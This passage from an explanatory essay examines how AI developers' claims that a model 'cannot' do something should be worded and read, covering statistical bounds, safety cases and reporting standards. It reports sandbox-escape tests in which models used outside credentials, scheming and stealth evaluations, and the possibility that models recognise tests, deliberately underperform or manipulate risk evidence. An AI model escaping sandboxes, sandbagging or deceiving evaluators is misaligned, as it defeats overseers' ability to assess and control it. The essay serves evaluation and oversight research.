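The reason given for the claim about novel weapons is that Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. A known weakness that keeps recurring is better evidence than a record of failures alone, because it explains why the model fails and suggests what might change the result. But Anthropic had expressed some uncertainty about whether Mythos 5.1 itself fell short of CB-2, so a conclusion based on the comparison is also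 uncertain.

Some claims are about safeguards rather than ability. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. If Mythos can help with an attack and Fable can't, the safeguards are the reason. The claim then depends on how often users can get around the safeguards, and tests of the model's knowledge are irrelevant to it.

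Anthropic also published Mythos 5.2 test results on an action that did occur: escaping from a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running software. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model was less inclined to escape than its predecessors in controlled tests. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the older Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

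The percentage alone doesn't show how precise the result is, because 4 events in 128 scenarios and 31 in 1,000 both come to 3.1 percent. If the scenarios were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 0.9 to 7.8 percent for the smaller test and 2.1 to 4.4 percent for the larger one. In either case, the difference from Opus 5.5 could easily be chance, and telling the two rates apart reliably would take roughly 120,000 scenarios per model. The drop from 39 percent is much too large to be chance, but some of it could come from the model recognizing tests better, the effect that cheema wants Anthropic to measure.

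A rate of 3.1 percent is compatible with a low-risk rating. The test measured how often the model used an opening that testers had left for it. In real use, such openings may be rarer, most uses of them may do little harm, and monitoring may stop the rest. The rating therefore depends on the strength of real sandboxes and monitors, which needs its own evidence. It does not imply that the model cannot leave its sandbox.

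METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worded its own negative claim about Mythos 5.2 more cautiously, as a judgement about probability. It was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### Safety cases that rely on inability

In a *safety case*, a developer lays out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system's risks are acceptable in a particular use. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) covers scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It describes an inability argument as one that holds even if humans do nothing to prevent the harm. One version is that the system can't scheme, and another is that it can't cause unacceptable harm even if it does. To support either, developers identify the capabilities the harm would require, define tasks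 that measure them, and use the results to estimate the probability that the model can do each task.

A 2024 template that AISI staff helped write follows this pattern for cyberattacks, using simpler proxy tasks in place of real attacks. The argument holds only if every realistic attack requires the skills in the proxy tasks. If attackers could combine the model with a tool that supplies the missing skill, the model's failure on the proxy tasks would prove little.

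Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as potentially strong if developers show a large safety margin to allow for later improvements in the software around the model. They gave the arguments one weak rating, for how well they will work for more capable systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities, so its developer would need a different argument.

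Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed public example, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, in 2025. They argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming AI system would need to evade oversight as skilfully as the best humans could (*stealth*) and have a basic understanding of its own situation (*situational awareness*), so a model that lacks either ability is safe in this respect. They ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness on models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no concerning level of either.

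The argument has useful redundancy because it fails only if the model has both abilities. If each set of tests had a 10 percent chance of missing an ability the model has, and the errors were independent, the chance of missing both would be 1 percent. But the errors may not be independent, because a model with both abilities might also recognise the tests and fail them on purpose. The chance of missing both could then be much closer to 10 percent.

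In April 2026, six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a critique that took about four person-months of work. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and open-sourcing its tests. DeepMind clarified its main claim for the reviewers before they started and could comment on a draft.

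Many of the reviewers' objections concern what the claim covers. The safety case doesn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. The case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the claim was about the model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory. They point out that the argument won't hold indefinitely, because developers are improving situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth to make their products more useful.

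They also challenge the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, because the companies' ordinary controls failed to stop a bad change. Only the CrowdStrike loss exceeds the reviewers' own $1 billion limit, but one counterexample is enough to refute the premise. A weaker premise might hold, for instance that stealth is necessary where several people check every change for sabotage, but DeepMind would then have to show that such checks exist.

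Barrett and colleagues found "moderate confirmation" that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show expert-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. They decided against expressing these verdicts in numbers because the evidence overlapped and the necessary probabilities were highly subjective. They thought the main disputes were about whether the tasks measure the right ability and whether the results carry over to deployment. Running the same 16 tests more times would not settle either dispute.

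Drawing on experience in other industries, they argue that behavioural tests of a system whose workings are unknown can't by themselves justify a high-stakes deployment. This conclusion applies to almost every claim that a powerful model can't perform an action. They also want evidence about the developer's processes and organisation. They judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, though they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

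The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins with a similar claim, that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The report lists among its limitations that the models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The argument can tolerate some error in the claim because it also rests on how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether monitoring would catch them.

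### Audits of published results

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their statistical tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds "implied by their accompanying policy claims". Their abstract doesn't name the evaluations. Since the policies don't state a permitted rate, an auditor has to infer one, and a developer can dispute it only by stating another. The verdict depends on the rate chosen. Fifty independent trials with no success give an upper limit of 5.8 percent, which is low enough if the policy implies a limit of 10 percent but far too high if it implies 1 percent.

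In a preliminary review of what outsiders can check, Kaur examined nine documents about GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models, dated from 2023 to May 2025. Only one result came with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total, and the Claude 2 result discussed earlier fits its description. None of the documents described how strongly the trials were related. The review can't show whether reporting has improved since May 2025.

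Kaur also calculated what eight public benchmark suites could detect. If a model's rate of harmful output were 1 in 1,000, the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT would elicit no harmful output 73 percent of the time, and the 520 prompts in AdvBench would elicit none 59 percent of the time. Seven of the eight suites have enough prompts to support a 95 percent limit at a rate of 1 in 100.

Comparing models requires even more data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1 percent, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model. A comparison using AdvBench would detect the improvement only 23 percent of the time. These calculations assume independent prompts and typical harm rates from published estimates, which are sparse for the newest models. They show that some tests are too small to support certain claims, but not that the claims are false.

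### Where rare successes matter

Developers have a reasonable reply to much of this criticism. Many thresholds concern what a model can do reliably, not what it might do once in a thousand attempts. A model that did a researcher's job properly only once in a thousand attempts couldn't replace the researcher. To show that a model falls short of such a threshold, testers only need an average score well below the required level. An upper limit of 5.8 percent from 50 trials would be enough if the tasks represented the job and the testers brought out the model's best performance.

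The reply is weakest at that proviso. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a test establishes a lower bound on a system's abilities, because the system may perform significantly better in real applications than in a controlled test. A developer can answer this objection only with better tasks and better elicitation, not with more trials.

The reply also works less well for tasks that a user can repeat and check. For example, a program can often check automatically whether an attack on software has worked. If a model succeeds in 1 in 1,000 independent attempts, a user who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. A low average score is therefore little reassurance for such tasks, and the test has to show that the success rate is well below one divided by the number of attempts an attacker can make.

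Claims about safeguards and about a model's own conduct depend on rare events. One critical jailbreak is enough to defeat a safeguard if its finder shares it, and one act of sabotage could matter in a system that runs millions of times. Stein-Perlman considers the stakes of misuse relatively low for models that developers can withdraw, because small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse does. This is a reason to accept a higher rate of minor failures, but it would not apply if the first failure were a serious one.

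Developers also point out that they don't rely on test scores alone. For its September 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and background information on earlier models. It also had ten business days of access to run a small number of its own tests. No formula for the number of trials covers this mix of evidence, but a judgement based on all of it can be better than one based on any single test.

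Combining several kinds of evidence strengthens a claim only to the extent that each could be wrong independently of the others. The benchmark scores, the questionnaire and the interview all came from Anthropic, which could also edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The August Risk Report's claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" has the same problem. The report cites four lines of evidence, none of which supports more than "unlikely" by itself. Two of them are experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones, and both would be wrong if a model could hide its goals well enough.

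The analysis may also stop being independent. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that developers would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence. The August report already includes Claude's review of its risk assessment.

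## How should a claim of inability be worded and read?

When a developer writes that a model "cannot" do something, readers usually have to guess how strong the claim is. Some older fields avoid this problem by assigning fixed meanings to their terms for "almost impossible". They also require evidence beyond a low estimated probability.

### How other fields define their words

Makers of large aircraft must show that any catastrophic failure, meaning one that would kill several people, is "extremely improbable". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines this term both in words and as a number in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Nobody should expect the failure to occur during the total operating life of all aircraft of that type, and its average probability must be about one in a billion per flight hour or less. A calculated value up to three times as high may still qualify.

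The FAA does not accept a low calculated probability of failure as sufficient on its own. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates it to be. The manufacturer must also justify its assumptions, data sources and methods, because the FAA generally considers a purely numerical analysis insufficient. The manufacturer's safety claim applies only if it follows the approved design and airlines follow the approved procedures for operation and maintenance. For emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA found no workable scenarios for calculating a probability, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

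Nuclear regulators call a sequence of events "practically eliminated" if it is physically impossible, or if it can be considered extremely unlikely with high confidence. The term covers sequences that could cause a large release of radioactive material, or a release so early that measures to protect people nearby would probably come too late. The definition contains no number. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024) treats practical elimination as part of the design of new plants, along with successive layers of protection.

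Manufacturers can generally label a medical device "sterile" if the chance that a living microorganism remains on it is at most one in a million, a figure called the *sterility assurance level*. Instead of testing millions of devices, they often find a treatment time that kills a million highly resistant spores, then double it. If each half of the treatment divides the average number of living spores by a million, a device that started with a million spores ends with an average of one millionth of a spore. This extrapolation depends on a well-studied pattern in how microbes die. Nobody knows of a comparable pattern that would let testers extrapolate a language model's leak rate that far.

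The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors a scale on which "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10 percent, "extremely unlikely" at most 5 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1 percent. Authors rate their confidence separately, based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. An "extremely unlikely" outcome in a climate report can therefore have a 1 in 20 chance, which would be far too high for a nuclear accident. An AI developer who uses such a phrase needs to state the probability it stands for.

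The developer also needs the kind of evidence that supports the phrase in its original field. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that engineers consider aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout development, with testing as only one step. It objects that many safety cases for advanced AI rest on the developer having found no problem at deployment.

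### Ten parts of a claim

A reader can check a claim of inability only if it specifies what the testers did and what the result covers. The table gives these details for the office agent, again assuming that the judge caught 50 out of 50 known leaks.

| Part of the claim | The office agent |
|---|---|
| Event | Customer data reaches someone outside the company |
| System | The tested version of the model, with its instructions, sampling settings, permissions and tools |
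| Trial | One task run, from the incoming message to the last action |
| Source of inputs | 60 scenarios written by the testers, with 10 runs of each |
| Elicitation | Ordinary requests for data; nobody searched for messages that cause leaks |
| Counts | 0 leaks in 600 runs |
| Judge | A check of the logs that caught 50 of 50 known leaks |
| Bound | An average leak rate of at most 0.66% on these scenarios, at 95% confidence |
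| Deployment volume | 1,000 runs a month, with no limit claimed for real use |
| Expiry | After six months, or earlier if the model, instructions, permissions or tools change |

The 0.66 percent limit allows for leaks that the judge might miss, but it covers only the 60 scenarios. If the testers had drawn those scenarios at random from the company's mail, the limit for the agent's work in general would be 6.4 percent, because only the 60 scenarios would count as independent. At that rate, 1,000 runs a month would produce an average of 64 leaks. But the testers wrote the scenarios themselves, so the company can't claim even the 6.4 percent limit without evidence that the scenarios resemble real work.

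The choice of six months is a judgement, because there is no formula for how quickly users' requests will change. A fixed date at least prevents the company from citing the result indefinitely.

### From sample size to claim

Kaur arranges possible claims in a "ladder" by how many clean, independent trials each one needs. The table gives these numbers for four event rates. The claims about odds compare each rate with half that rate.

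| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate has some upper limit at 95% confidence | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of the higher rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system at this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of the higher rate have fallen to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
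| The odds of the higher rate have fallen to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

With 520 clean prompts, a developer concerned about a rate of 1 in 100 can claim that the odds have fallen to a tenth. Kaur considers this claim stronger than anything in current system cards. If the rate of concern is 1 in 10,000, the developer can state only an upper limit of about 1 in 174.

The first claim can always be made but may be useless, since ten trials without a success give an upper limit of 26 percent. Even if the office agent's testers had drawn their 60 scenarios at random, it is the only claim they could have made about the agent's work in general.

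### What a report should disclose

Kaur also proposes that developers complete a 22-field reporting template for each category of harm. The fields include the trial unit, the exact counts, the correlation between related trials, and the rate at which the same procedure finds the event in a positive control. If the harm may be too rare for any affordable test to detect, Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

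*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a broader standard, with 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Drafts received comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. STREAM covers details that Kaur's template omits, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the tools provided and how well graders agreed with each other. Its criteria also include confidence intervals and the number of runs, but not the correlation between trials or the results of a positive control.

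A developer reporting a clean record would do best to combine the two. Neither asks for the deployment volume, but STREAM asks for predictions about near-term performance, which would help set an expiry date.

STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, so a full score doesn't mean that the test was good or that the model is safe. Developers may leave out details that could help an attacker, provided an independent body sees them and the report includes that body's statement.

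One criterion covers which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether the developer chose them before the test. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues treat a score below 60 percent, the level of human novices, as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. They reason that the multiple-choice test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A model that fails an easy version of a task probably can't do the hard one, but a model that fails a very hard test might still have lesser abilities that are dangerous.

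A claim of inability should include how the model was elicited, as another invented example in the standard shows. A model averages 47.3 percent on a test under standard conditions, but scores 63.7 percent with additional supporting software, more computation and the best of five attempts. If the threshold were 60 percent, only the first result would appear to rule the capability out.

### Three sentences rewritten

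"Our agent cannot send customer data outside the company" suggests that something prevents leaks. The 600 runs don't show this, and the agent regularly writes to suppliers. The company could say instead:

> Our agent did not send customer data outside the company in 600 test runs. Its average leak rate on the 60 scenarios we tested could still be as high as 1 run in 150, at 95 percent confidence.

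This version gives the possible rate of leaks instead of saying that at least 99.3 percent of runs are safe. The two figures are equivalent, but readers may react to them differently. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends stating the chance of the bad outcome, citing medical research in which patients were more likely to accept a drug when told the chance of having no side effects.

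"Our agent showed no sign of sending customer data outside the company" could be true because the agent is safe or because the log check is poor. A better version describes the check:

> Our log check flagged no leaks in 600 test runs. In a separate test it caught all 50 known leaks, which shows with 97.5 percent confidence that it detects at least 93 percent of leaks of those kinds. We have not measured how well it detects customer names spread across several replies.

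"We rule out our agent sending customer data outside the company" needs a rate. If the company chose a limit before testing, it could write:

> Before testing, we set a limit of 1 leak in 100 runs, averaged over our 60 scenarios. The results rule out a higher average rate at 95 percent confidence, but not a rate of 1 in 1,000 or frequent leaks in situations we did not test.

A headline or sales page may not have room for all this. "No leaks in 600 runs of 60 test scenarios" is short and accurate, and can link to the full claim.

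### How to read common phrases

Most published claims don't include all ten parts. The wording gives some indication of which part to look for first.

| Phrase | What it usually reports | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| "Did not" | The result of particular trials | The number of trials, the source of the inputs and the accuracy of the judge |
| "No evidence of" | The result of a search | Whether the same search finds the event in a system known to produce it |
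| "Unable to" | Failed attempts at a task | The tools, time, training and number of attempts that testers allowed |
| "Cannot" | A barrier, a low rate or failure under strong elicitation | Which of these the developer means, and the evidence for it |
| "Rule out" | A judgement that a capability or rate is below some level | The level, the confidence, and whether the developer chose the level in advance |

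"Did not" is the easiest of these to verify, but it covers only the runs that were made. "No evidence of" can be weaker than it sounds, because it is true even if nobody looked. "Unable to" makes a result sound like a lasting property of the model, although a later test with better tools may reverse the result.

A claim can also change between a report's technical chapters and its summary. If a chapter says that a model failed all 20 attempts at a task and the summary says that it "cannot" do the task, the evidence is still 20 attempts, so the reader should rely on the chapter.

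### Letting an authority set the limit

Even a complete claim does not settle whether the rate is low enough. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that before the system is tested, a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and define the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer would then test the system, calculate a statistical upper limit on its failure rate, and receive a certificate only if this limit was no higher than the acceptable probability. A material change to the system or its use would require a new test.

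They compare the first step, deciding how many failures are acceptable, to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. They argue that statistics can't settle this question. Without a public decision, the developer chooses the number privately.

For the second step, Levy and Perl recommend two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes an input such as a photograph, makes many randomly altered copies, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy. If these values follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA calculates how often they would cross the failure threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error.

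Like activation extrapolation, RoMA can estimate a failure rate without observing a failure, but its estimate depends on the shape of the curve far from the data. On small networks with about 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of exact calculations. In a test of a language model on text with typing errors, it estimated a robustness of 94.44 percent when the true value was 94.61 percent. The error of 0.17 percentage points is small for a system that fails about 5 percent of the time, but it is 1.7 million times the limit of one in a billion that Levy and Perl use in their main example, an automatic emergency brake.

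The brake example uses no measurements from a real system, and its limit is far too low for the method to check. gRoMA calculates its margin using *Hoeffding's inequality*, a formula that works for any values between 0 and 1 but is very cautious for rare events. Reducing the margin to one in a billion at 99 percent confidence would take about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> images, compared with 4.6 billion trials with no events for the zero-event test. For a limit of 1 in 100 at 95 percent confidence, gRoMA would need about 15,000 inputs and the zero-event test only 299.

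Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, that random sampling can miss a small group of inputs that cause catastrophic failures, and that the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the chosen range. They also note that when inputs contain typing errors, a language model's confidence values often don't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee doesn't hold. One of their remedies is to narrow the range of inputs until the values fit the curve, and to state which inputs the certificate excludes. Stating the exclusions is honest, but the excluded inputs may be the ones users most need to know about.

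The first step doesn't depend on these tools. An authority could set a limit of 1 leak in 100 runs for messages drawn at random from a company's mail, and an independent tester could check it with 299 different messages. This approach would work for language models too, as long as testing could verify the limit. For rarer and more serious events, the authority would have to require design evidence, as the FAA does.

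### Objections to numerical claims

A number can make a judgement look like a measurement. In their 2025 study, Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It depended on seven elements, each with an illustrative probability. Multiplying the probabilities gave 20 percent confidence, while a more cautious method that adds up the doubts gave zero. To reach 95 percent overall, each element would need a confidence p of

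$$p=0.95^{1/7}\approx 0.993$$

Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify 99.3 percent confidence in claims about such uncertain matters. The methods also penalise thoroughness, because each added element lowers the total. They concluded that these numbers are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than as absolute measures of confidence.

This is a good reason not to announce that an AI system is "99 percent certain" to be safe, but a weaker reason not to report a bound from a test. The probabilities in the safety case were degrees of belief, whereas zero leaks in 600 runs is a count that anyone with the logs can check. The test may not represent real use, and the company can describe that doubt in words next to the number, as IPCC authors do with their confidence ratings.

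Vague wording doesn't remove the uncertainty. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer may do better with a limited numerical claim than an absolute one. A claim that losses above a stated amount have at most a stated probability would be easier to defend than a claim that a system poses no cyber risk. They also want developers to define "unacceptable risk" by the size and probability of the harm.

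A regulator has to approve or refuse a product, and a court has to decide whether a company broke a rule, but both can base these decisions on numerical evidence. The FAA, for example, either certifies an aircraft or doesn't, and its evidence consists partly of probabilities. It treats its numerical limits as guidelines and can refuse a design that meets them. Lawmakers who adopt a statistical test must accept that a system will sometimes pass even though its true rate of performing the action is above the limit, and calling approved systems "incapable" would hide that risk.

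The last objection is that a fixed limit encourages developers to do just enough to pass. A zero-event test partly counters this, because a system's rate must be about 1/58 of the limit for it to have a 95 percent chance of passing. Developers lose this incentive to get well below the limit if they can repeat failed tests in private or choose easy inputs. Kaur therefore recommends that developers register their plans and decision rules in advance, and that independent bodies keep some test inputs secret.

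Secret inputs don't help if the system can recognise that it is being tested. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a warning for AI developers. Software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Similarly, an AI developer can score real runs after release, and should withdraw the claim of inability if the results contradict it.
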